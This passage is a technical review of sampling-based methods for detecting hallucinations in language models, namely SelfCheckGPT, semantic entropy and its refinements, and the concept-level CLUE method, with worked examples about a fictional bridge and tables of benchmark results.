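The first row of the table applies the prompting variant to the sentence "The Tarnvik Bridge in Norway opened in 1904 to a design by Berg", checking it against the other four samples. The remaining rows check the sentence's three facts separately, which SelfCheckGPT does not do.

| Text to check | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
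| The whole sentence | No | No | No | No | 1.0 |
| The bridge is in Norway. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.0 |
| The bridge opened in 1904. | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.5 |
| Berg designed the bridge. | No | No | No | No | 1.0 |

No other sample names Berg, so none supports the full sentence, which gets the worst possible score, 1.0. Without the words "to a design by Berg", it would score 0.5. A sentence with a false country, year and designer would also score 1.0, so the score doesn't show whether one detail is in doubt or all of them. This is an example of the information entanglement that Wang and colleagues describe. The entailment variant would give nearly the same result, because all four samples contradict the sentence on the designer.

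The question-answering variant would behave differently. If it asked one question about each fact, with answer options that let the samples disagree, its basic score would be 0.5, the average of 0, 0.5 and 1. This average obscures the samples' total disagreement about the designer because it also includes their agreement about the country. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that one sentence can mix true and false information, and mention splitting sentences into single facts as a finer alternative.

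### The 2023 experiment

To test the variants, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. They chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones. Annotators labelled 761 of the 1,908 sentences as major errors, meaning that the sentence was entirely invented, 631 as minor errors and 516 as accurate. Two annotators labelled each of 201 sentences. Their agreement was substantial on whether a sentence contained an error and moderate on how serious it was. When they disagreed, the researchers used the worse label.

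The main measure was AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that the method flags. The curve shows how precision changes as the method flags more sentences. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR has a chance level that depends on the share of sentences that are wrong. Since 73% of the sentences contained an error, random scores achieve 72.96 out of 100.

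The table also gives the AUC-PR for the harder task of finding the major errors after removing the 32 entirely invented passages. The last column gives the correlation, multiplied by 100, between a passage's average score and the annotators' average label. The scores in the second and third rows come from GPT-3's own token probabilities.

| Method | Sentences with any error | Major errors, harder task | Accurate sentences | Whole passages |
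|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
| Average NLL | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
| Maximum NLL | 87.51 | 35.88 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| Unigram (max) | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| Entailment | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| Prompting | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

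Prompting and entailment clearly beat the token probabilities. The other three variants did not beat maximum NLL at finding sentences with an error, although, unlike maximum NLL, they needed 20 extra samples. Entailment and prompting also correlate far better with human judgements of whole passages than the token-probability scores do. Manakul and colleagues write that this is true of all the variants, but BERTScore is ahead of maximum NLL by only 0.35 points.

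On the harder task, the best variant's AUC-PR of 53.19 is well above the chance level of 29.72 but far from reliable. So part of its success in the first column comes from passages in which nearly everything was invented and the samples had little in common.

Manakul and colleagues also tested self-checking with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of the model's own samples. The prompting variant's score for detecting sentences with any error hardly changed (93.59), but its score on the harder task rose from 53.19 to 65.26, and its correlation for whole passages rose from 78 to 86. As one would expect, agreement with a trustworthy text is better evidence than agreement with more output from the same model, though such a text is often unavailable.

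Twenty samples may be more than the method needs. With four, the correlation for whole passages was 76.47, less than two points lower than with twenty. Scoring single sentences probably requires more than four. If half of all possible samples support a sentence, the standard error of its score is 0.25 with four samples and 0.11 with twenty. Averaging over the roughly eight sentences in a passage removes much of this noise.

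In the main prompting results, ChatGPT judged the passages GPT-3 had written. In a comparison with four samples, GPT-3 could also check its own passages, with a correlation of 73.11, compared with 76.47 for ChatGPT.

### Self-checking in the comparisons of 2025 and 2026

These results are from 2023 and concern one model, now obsolete, that made an error in almost three out of four sentences. The method still performs well on the same passages. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, reran the prompting variant with two newer and much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and got an AUC-PR of 92 and 90. Their own method, which asks the model a new question about each key fact in the text, reached 86 and 85. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), which also checks single facts, scored 92.45, about the same as the original SelfCheckGPT. Bouchard and colleagues (2026) studied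 whether checking smaller units finds more errors in other long texts.

Results were worse for short answers to factual questions. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the prompting variant's AUC-PR ranged from 54 to 86 across three sets of questions. The lowest result, for Llama on a set called WebQA, may be barely better than chance. Gupta and colleagues don't give Llama's error rate there, but three other models they tested were wrong on 46% to 50% of the same questions. With Llama, the prompting variant was also slower than Gupta and colleagues' own method, taking 13.4 seconds per question instead of 9.5, and the question-answering variant took 58.9.

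*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing detection methods on 17 datasets with the same prompts, outputs and labels for every method. It uses five samples per question and includes the BERTScore and entailment variants, but not the prompting variant, which performed best in 2023. The table shows some of its AUROCs for question answering, averaged over eight datasets. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether its own answer is true, and the score is the probability it assigns to "False". SAPLMA is a classifier trained on the network's internal states, using answers labelled as right or wrong.

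| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.729 | 0.712 | 0.621 | 0.603 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Perplexity, which needs only the output being tested, matched or beat both variants on all four models. In 2023, the entailment variant did much better than average NLL, which ranks outputs in the same order as perplexity. The change may come from the shorter answers, the newer models or the smaller number of samples, but the comparison can't separate these causes. On news summaries by Llama 3.2 3B, however, the entailment variant had the highest AUROC of all the methods, 0.700.

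In a second benchmark, *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), self-evaluation also did better than agreement among five samples, with an AUROC of 0.688 against 0.638. The benchmark covered 600 answers from four models with at most three billion parameters. The order reverses when every combination of model and subject gets the same weight, with agreement at 0.686 and self-evaluation at 0.627. However, that reversal depends on a set of commonsense questions with only five wrong answers.

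How well comparing samples works also depends on the difficulty of the questions. Using Llama 3.1 8B and 20 samples, Xia and colleagues found that average entailment between samples had the best AUROC of all the methods they tested on trivia questions and was among the best on elementary maths problems. It did poorly on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for the strongest models of 2024, where methods based on asking the model about its confidence did best. One possible reason is that when a model has very little knowledge of a subject, its samples disagree on nearly every question, including the few it gets right.

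The comparison step works less well on mathematics and science. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) applied SelfCheckGPT to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The prompting variant's correlation with human labels fell from 74 on the Wikipedia-style passages to 17 on the competition problems, and the entailment variant's fell from 74 to 5. Two contributing causes are probably that correct solutions can take different routes and that entailment models learn from ordinary sentences. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the entailment variant was also close to guessing on questions about theorems, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.56, while BERTScore reached 0.59 to 0.74.

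The AUC-PR for errors on the competition problems does not show this failure, because high values are easy to reach when most of the items are wrong. It was still 92 for prompting and 88 for entailment, but another detector in the same study also scored 88 with a correlation of only 3.

Better comparison methods cannot catch a mistake that every sample repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. If this trend continues, comparing samples will find a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

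A second model can reveal some of these repeated mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B always gave the same wrong answer. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) likewise found that adding agreement with another model improved detection, even when that model was weaker. To save money, its method consults the second model only when agreement among the first model's samples falls in a middle range. It therefore doesn't check the errors that Tan and colleagues counted, because the first model's samples agree completely on them.

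## Uncertainty about the meaning of an answer: semantic entropy

Asked for the capital of France, a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "London". Ordinary entropy treats these as three different outcomes, although the first two differ only in wording. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts answers with the same meaning into one group and then measures the entropy of the groups. Their example compares two sets of answers with the same probabilities:

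| Probability | All meanings differ | Two answers share a meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| 0.1 | London | London |
| **Ordinary entropy** | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In the right-hand column, Paris has a total probability of 0.9, so the semantic entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33. Ordinary entropy overstates the uncertainty about an answer more when there are more ways to phrase it. If a model always gives the same answer but has eight equally likely ways to phrase it, its ordinary entropy is ln 8, or 2.08, which is more than twice that of the model that divides its probability among three cities.

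### From samples to groups

The procedure starts by sampling several answers to the same prompt, usually five or ten. An entailment model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other. The model receives the question along with each answer, because "Paris" is not a statement by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris".

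The algorithm takes the samples one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, adds it to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. One comparison per group is enough as long as equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The output of entailment models is sometimes not transitive. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) counted the pairs of answers whose grouping contradicted the entailment model's result for that pair in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. With five short answers to each trivia question, they found only about three or four such pairs per hundred questions.

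The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts s that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all texts s in c,

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), over all meanings c.

Nobody can list every meaning, so researchers estimate this value from the samples. Suppose that a model gives the three answers in the right-hand column of the table, once each. Three published estimators then give three different results:

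| Estimator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over groups (2023) | −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) / 2 | 1.20 |
| Groups weighted by probability (2024) | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| Groups weighted by number of samples (2024) | −(⅔ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln ⅓) | 0.64 |

The formula that Kuhn and colleagues print for the 2023 estimator is biased, although they describe the estimator as unbiased. It gives every group the same weight, so once both cities have appeared, the result stays at 1.20 no matter how many samples follow. An average over samples would approach 0.33, because it would count Paris nine times as often as London. In a blog post about their 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues report that weighting by probability gave much better results.

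Their weighted estimator divides each group's probability by the total for all the groups found:

SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ), where P(Cᵢ) = p(cᵢ | x) / (p(c₁ | x) + p(c₂ | x) + …).

The division is necessary because Farquhar and colleagues first normalize each sample's probability for length, and the normalized values can add up to more than one.

A version called discrete semantic entropy sets P(Cᵢ) to the share of samples in group i. It needs no token probabilities, so it works on black-box models. In this example, it would approach 0.33 with more samples. The score is coarse when there are few samples. With five, there are only seven possible combinations of group sizes, so the score can take only seven values and many questions will tie.

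### The bridge sentences and the size of a meaning

Each of the five sentences about the Tarnvik Bridge names a different designer, so no sentence implies any other, and the algorithm puts each one in its own group. The discrete semantic entropy is therefore still ln 5, or 1.61, the maximum for five samples. The agreement on Norway does not lower it, because the method treats each whole answer as one meaning. Semantic entropy is therefore a sequence-level score. If the prompt had asked only for the country, all five answers would have formed one group, and the entropy would have been zero. For paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and ask separate questions about each.

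Even a short answer can contain more or less detail than the question requires. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the samples formed two groups and the method flagged a correct answer as unreliable. The method made the opposite mistake on a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, placing "brain" and "central nervous system" in the same group although only "brain" is right. Farquhar and colleagues advise anyone planning to use the method to check some groups by hand.

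### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters that had no training as chat assistants. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, which the model had to answer from memory, and CoQA contains questions about a passage supplied in the prompt. An answer counted as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. These are the results for the largest model, with ten samples per question:

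| Measure | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were correct | 50.6% | 82.3% |
| Average number of meanings when the answer was correct | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Average number of meanings when it was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of the number of meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

On both datasets, semantic entropy beat ordinary entropy with and without length normalization, the average word overlap between samples, and a method called P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true. Its lead over length-normalized entropy grew with the number of samples. Counting the groups was nearly as good on TriviaQA, so the benefit there came more from the grouping than from the probabilities. According to Farquhar and colleagues, errors in the code that handled tokens made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

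In their 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues narrowed the method's aim to detecting "confabulations", their word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that they change when the model answers again. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes named G12D instead. The researchers do not expect semantic entropy to find errors that a model repeats every time.

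They tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary maths. The models answered in one sentence and without the reference passages, because with the passages they made too few errors to study. For each question, they computed the entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1 and tested an eleventh answer sampled at temperature 0.1. They used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment and GPT-4 to compare the answers with the reference answers.

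| Method | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy, length-normalized | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that confabulations are one of the main categories of error. They reason that the trained classifier could in principle find errors of every kind, yet did worse than a method that finds only arbitrary ones. This inference is weak, because the classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset and may have learned too little. In later tests by Li and colleagues, a classifier of this type did far better than semantic entropy.

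Farquhar and colleagues estimate that the extra reliability requires about ten times as much computation as a plain answer. They consider five samples sufficient for most purposes.

### Results with newer models

Semantic entropy's large lead in 2024 has not held up in recent comparisons. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question from four newer models. The table shows AUROCs averaged over eight sets of questions. Lexical similarity measures only how many words the samples share.

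| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Ordinary entropy, length-normalized | 0.661 | 0.697 | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |

Semantic entropy did worst of the three measures on every model, and perplexity did best. On maths problems with step-by-step solutions, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.52 for the two Llama models, against 0.76 and 0.73 for ordinary entropy. A likely reason is that an entailment model rarely classifies two long solutions as equivalent, even when they reach the same result. If every solution forms its own group, every problem gets the maximum semantic entropy.

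Pawar and colleagues had the opposite problem. For many wrong answers, the samples all fell into one group, perhaps partly because the study grouped them by embeddings. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across their seven benchmarks. *BEACON* (2026), which combines many signals in one detector, used two-way entailment instead and still measured an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. Semantic entropy was nevertheless the most informative of the detector's inputs.

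Semantic entropy still performs well on models like those in the *Nature* paper. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86 for a Llama 2 model and 0.73 to 0.84 for a Falcon model, using very short answers to questions from four of the same five datasets. The method seems to work best when answers are short and the model guesses differently each time, which newer models may do less often. Aichberger and colleagues' results fall between these extremes, with discrete semantic entropy slightly trailing the NLL of a single greedy output.

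### Degrees of similarity in place of groups

Semantic entropy groups answers that have the same meaning, but ignores how similar the groups are to each other. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as from "house". A model whose answers vary between "apple" and "granny smith" should get a lower uncertainty score than one whose answers vary between "apple" and "house".

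Their method replaces the groups with a table of similarities, called a kernel, which has a row and a column for every sample. Dividing the table by the number of samples makes its diagonal add up to one. The eigenvalues of the divided table, which measure its weight along independent directions, then also add up to one, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

VNE = −(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …).

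Physicists call this quantity the von Neumann entropy. For two answers with similarity a, the eigenvalues are (1 + a)/2 and (1 − a)/2. The entropy is 0.69 if the answers are unrelated (a = 0) and 0 if they are identical (a = 1), the same values that hard grouping gives for two separate groups and for one group. A similarity of 0.8 gives an entropy of 0.33, which hard grouping of two samples cannot produce.

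In the bridge example, we can measure the similarity of two sentences by the share of facts on which they agree. Pairs with the same year agree on two of the three facts, and other pairs agree only on the country. The von Neumann entropy of the five sentences is then 1.19, compared with 1.61 for hard groups. This score reflects the partial agreement, but it still doesn't show that the country is certain and the designer is not.

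Nikitin and colleagues use an entailment model to measure the similarity between answers, and treat these similarities as connections in a network. They then apply a heat kernel, which spreads similarity through the network so that two answers become more similar if both resemble a third. They prove that their method generalizes semantic entropy and can distinguish cases to which semantic entropy gives the same score. They also report better error detection across 60 combinations of model and dataset.

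Other tests suggest that the gain is small when the answers are short. For the Llama 2 and Falcon models mentioned above, Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found that the AUROCs of kernel language entropy and semantic entropy differed by at most 0.013. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, replaced the entailment model with embeddings, which take less compute to compare. Their version averaged an AUROC of 0.793 over 30 combinations of older models and datasets, and largely tied with semantic entropy. It worked best with settings that gave high similarity only to nearly identical answers, which is close to sorting the answers into hard groups again.

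Measuring how similar answers are helps more when grouping them by meaning fails. On Pawar and colleagues' handwritten cheques, semantic entropy performed at chance for GPT-5.4, while the von Neumann entropy of the embedding similarities reached an AUROC of 0.774. With that model, von Neumann entropy was at least as good as semantic entropy on all seven benchmarks. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, its AUROC on the cheques was only 0.581.

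Two related methods also don't group the answers. Semantic nearest neighbour entropy uses each answer's similarity to its closest neighbours, and the user has to choose a similarity function and a scale. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) splits the von Neumann entropy into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data or the question, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. In Pawar and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.4, epistemic uncertainty did no better than ordinary semantic entropy, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.63, although it ought to be the better sign of an error.

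### Meanings that no sample happened to show

A small sample can also miss some of the model's possible answers. If Paris has a probability of 0.9 and London 0.1, ten samples will all name Paris about 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy will then be zero instead of 0.33. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that discrete semantic entropy is usually too low at ordinary sample sizes.

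Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happened to catch. A standard solution, the Good-Turing estimate, uses the species that appear only once. If n samples form k groups and f₁ of those groups contain a single sample, then

estimated number of meanings = k × n / (n − f₁).

Ten samples in groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1 give 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, so the estimate is five meanings, one of them unseen. The formula fails for the five bridge sentences because each group contains only one sample, which makes the denominator zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, based on the entailment probabilities between samples, and use the result to correct the entropy.

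They compared ten-sample estimates with the semantic entropy of 100 samples for five models on four datasets. Their correction had the smallest error in all 20 cases. On biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error for Llama 3.1 8B from 1.68 to 0.80. However, a more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily detect wrong answers better. At detecting them, two estimates of the number of meanings ranked above all but one of the other black-box methods, while semantic nearest neighbour entropy came sixth of ten. In Pawar and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4, the corrections changed the AUROC by at most 0.025. When all the samples share one meaning, no group has only one member, so the Good-Turing estimate adds nothing.

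Evidential Semantic Entropy, proposed by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, uses token probabilities to calculate how much probability the model gives to texts that were not sampled. If the distinct sampled texts have a total probability of 0.8, the unsampled texts must have the remaining 0.2. Ordinary semantic entropy loses this information when it rescales the groups' probabilities to add up to one.

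Their example question is whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. The five samples are "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". The table compares the entropies in two cases, in bits (base-2 logarithms).

| | Few answers unseen | Many answers unseen |
|---|---|---|
| George VI, both spellings | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Each of the other three answers | 0.10 | 0.05 |
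| Unseen answers | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| **Evidential semantic entropy** | 1.83 | 2.20 |

(The paper prints a semantic entropy of 2 for both cases, but its probabilities give 1.55.)

The calculation uses evidence theory, which can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. "Queen elizabeth" is vague, so its probability goes to a set with two members, Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. The probability of the unseen answers goes to the set of all possible meanings, which here has five members: George VI, Elizabeth II, any other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anyone else. The method then divides each set's probability equally among its members and takes the entropy of the totals. In the first case, George VI gets 0.50 plus a fifth of 0.20, or 0.54.

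This can distinguish between questions that have the same semantic entropy. When asked who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, a Falcon model wrongly answered Charles Dickens in every sample. When asked about the reflective ability of heavenly bodies, it correctly answered "albedo" in every sample. Both questions had a semantic entropy of zero, but the unseen answers had a probability of 0.202 for the first and 0.099 for the second, and the evidential scores were 0.47 and 0.28.

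Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four datasets, with five samples per question. Their method beat each of seven competitors in a statistically significant majority of the 40 comparisons. Among chat-tuned models alone, its lead over kernel language entropy was not significant. The margins were modest. On TriviaQA, the method raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.832 for the smaller Llama 2 model and from 0.786 to 0.804 for the largest Falcon model. With the smaller Llama 2 model, the probability of unseen answers alone did slightly better than the full method on two of the four datasets.

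The method needs token probabilities and very short answers. The probability of a text shrinks with its length, so five sampled sentences usually account for only a tiny part of the total probability, and the rest counts as unseen. Length normalization cannot fix this, because the normalized values no longer add up to one. The unseen texts also include other wordings of meanings already sampled. A model that is certain of its answer but can phrase it in many ways would therefore get a high uncertainty score, which is the problem semantic entropy was meant to solve.

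## Uncertainty about a single concept: the CLUE method

CLUE, short for Concept-Level Uncertainty Estimation, gives a separate uncertainty score to each idea in a set of samples, whereas semantic entropy and its refinements give one score for a whole answer. Wang and colleagues presented it at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024.

### Information entanglement

Wang and colleagues designed CLUE to solve information entanglement. This problem occurs when one score covers both certain and uncertain facts, because nobody can tell from that score how uncertain the model is about each fact.

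Suppose a model's descriptions of a bridge always give the same location and opening year but vary among four equally likely designers. Its descriptions of a second bridge always give the same designer but vary between two equally likely countries and, independently, two equally likely opening years. Each bridge has four equally likely descriptions, so the entropy over meanings is ln 4, or about 1.39, for both. A user checking the uncertain facts would need to look up the first bridge's designer and the second bridge's country and opening year, but the entropy doesn't identify these facts.

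Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with text about the company Apple. CLUE gives an idea about Cupertino a score of 3.554 and an idea about a garage a score of 4.411, so the idea about the garage is more uncertain. A sequence-level method gives only one score to a sentence that contains both ideas. Sequence-level scores and CLUE scores are on different scales. The entailment variant of SelfCheckGPT, for instance, averages probabilities of contradiction, so its scores cannot exceed 1, while CLUE's scores have no fixed upper limit.

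### From five samples to a list of concepts

CLUE first draws five samples for the same prompt, which is probably enough. In tests of a similar method for claims, Bouchard and colleagues found that going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, while samples beyond the fifth usually added less than 0.01.

CLUE then prompts a language model to extract the concepts from the samples. For the first sentence about the Tarnvik Bridge, the model might return "location in Norway", "opening in 1904" and "design by Berg". If it finds three concepts in each sentence, the five samples yield a pooled list of 15.

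Many of these are duplicates, so the next step merges them. An entailment model compares the concepts in pairs, and CLUE treats two as the same if each implies the other with a score above 0.99. The bridge list then shrinks to eight concepts: Norway, the years 1904 and 1911, and five designers.

Semantic entropy also depends on two-way entailment, but a missed match does more harm there than in CLUE, because splitting one meaning into two raises the score. If CLUE fails to merge "opening in 1904" with "opened in 1904", each phrase should still get about the right score, because the method compares every concept with all five samples. The list is just longer, and the concept counts twice in any average. Merging two different ideas is worse, since one of them disappears from the list, so a threshold as strict as 0.99 makes sense.

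Such a strict threshold probably leaves duplicates. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compared 1,000 correct sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris", with the dataset's bare answers, such as "Paris". Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.27. Concepts should be easier to match than these pairs, because all concepts are short phrases.

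### Scoring a concept against a sample

CLUE then compares each remaining concept with each sample. The sample is the premise, and the hypothesis is a sentence of the form "This example is about …", completed with the concept. If e(sᵢ, c) is the entailment score of concept c for sample sᵢ, the uncertainty of the concept over N samples is the average negative logarithm:

U(c) = −(log e(s₁, c) + … + log e(s_N, c)) / N.

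A concept that every sample supports has a score near zero, and the score rises as support falls. For the bridge, this step takes 40 comparisons because each of the eight concepts is compared with each of the five samples.

CLUE's uncertainty score is closer to what Xia and colleagues call confidence, because CLUE scores 1904 and 1911 separately. The score for 1911 is higher because fewer samples support that year.

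The sentence "This example is about …" comes from a technique for sorting texts by topic without training a new classifier. The model card of Facebook's *bart-large-mnli*, the entailment model that CLUE uses, describes the technique. To test whether a text belongs to the category "politics", the user enters the text as the premise and "This text is about politics" as the hypothesis. The code on the card discards the neutral class, applies the softmax to the other two logits, and keeps the probability of entailment, which CLUE uses as e. The entailment variant of SelfCheckGPT does the same calculation but keeps the probability of contradiction.

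Checking whether a sentence is about a topic is a weaker test than checking whether it supports a fact. All five bridge sentences are about the bridge's designer, so the concept "the bridge's designer" should get an uncertainty near zero, even though no two samples name the same person. "Design by Berg" should get a high score, since only one sample supports it. Whether CLUE reveals the disagreement therefore depends on how the extracting model phrases the idea. A sentence that denies Berg's involvement is arguably also about a design by Berg, and the classifier might count it as support. Claim-level methods reduce this ambiguity by writing each idea as a complete statement.

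### Samples that neither support nor contradict a concept

Without the neutral class, the score for a sample that doesn't mention the concept depends on how the small remaining probability is split between the other two classes. If the probabilities are 0.95 for neutral, 0.04 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction, e is 0.8 and the sample adds 0.22 to the sum of negative logarithms. Swapping the last two probabilities lowers e to 0.2, and the sample then adds 1.61. In both cases, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to the sample neither supporting nor contradicting the concept.

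Such cases may be common. *AGSC* (2026), which describes a method for scoring long texts, found that 40% to 70% of generated sentences fell into the neutral class. On one dataset, the average probability of the chosen class was above 0.95 even when that class was neutral or contradiction. These figures are for sentences, and the proportion may differ for short concepts.

Bouchard and colleagues tested the effect of the neutral class on claims from five models and two datasets. The ordinary entailment probability, which includes the neutral class, did better than the version without it in all ten combinations of model and dataset. On biographies, the AUROCs were 0.72 to 0.79 with the neutral class and 0.68 to 0.79 without it. The study used a different entailment model and complete claims, so the size of the difference may not carry over to CLUE, but the results don't support CLUE's choice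 to leave the neutral class out.

### The effect of averaging logarithms

Suppose that the classifier gives an entailment score of 0.99 whenever a sample contains a concept and 0.01 whenever it doesn't. The negative logarithms are 0.01 and 4.61. For the year 1904, which three samples support and two do not, the uncertainty is

U = (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 4.61) / 5 = 1.85.

The table gives the scores for all the concepts. It also shows what happens if the classifier gives 0.001 instead of 0.01, and compares CLUE with a simpler score, 1 minus the average entailment.

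| Concept | Samples that support it | CLUE, low score 0.01 | CLUE, low score 0.001 | 1 − average, low score 0.01 | 1 − average, low score 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1904 | 3 | 1.85 | 2.77 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 1911 | 2 | 2.77 | 4.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Each designer | 1 | 3.69 | 5.53 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

CLUE separates the content that the sentence-level scores mixed together. Norway is almost certain, the year is doubtful, and each designer is very doubtful. A user who received sample 1 can see that the name Berg most needs checking.

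The size of the scores is harder to interpret. The samples are the same in both CLUE columns, yet the score for 1904 rises from 1.85 to 2.77. In the first column, 1911 also scores 2.77, so the same score can occur when three samples in five support a concept or when only two do. The simpler score hardly changes because 0.01 and 0.001 differ by less than 0.01, but CLUE uses their logarithms, which differ by about 2.3.

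If every low score changes by the same factor, the order of the concepts stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Real classifiers are less regular. The model card for *bart-large-mnli* tests the sentence "one day I will see the world" against four topics:

| Topic | Entailment score | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.9945 | 0.01 |
| Exploration | 0.9384 | 0.06 |
| Dancing | 0.0057 | 5.17 |
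| Cooking | 0.0018 | 6.31 |

The sentence mentions neither dancing nor cooking, but the negative logarithms of their scores differ by 1.14. A difference of this size would affect CLUE's results. If three of five samples supported a concept and the other two each scored 0.0057, the concept's uncertainty would be 2.07. If those two each scored 0.0018 instead, it would be 2.53.

This is because, when the contradiction logit entering the softmax is much larger than the entailment logit, the negative logarithm of e is approximately z_c − z_e, the gap between them. Once the classifier is confident, an average probability changes very little, but this gap can keep growing. A CLUE score therefore also measures how strongly the classifier favors contradiction over entailment in the samples that don't support the concept.

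In CLUE, one very low entailment score can outweigh several high ones. For example, one concept might score 0.5 on all five samples, while another scores 0.99 on four and 0.001 on the fifth. The second has the higher average entailment (0.79 against 0.50), but CLUE gives it the higher uncertainty (1.39 against 0.69).

This makes the method sensitive to single mistakes by the classifier. If the classifier misread one of the five bridge sentences and gave Norway 0.01 there, the uncertainty of Norway would rise from 0.01 to 0.93, half that of the concept 1904. Setting a minimum for the entailment scores would limit the effect of more extreme mistakes. Averaging the scores themselves, as Bouchard and colleagues do for claims, would limit the effect further.

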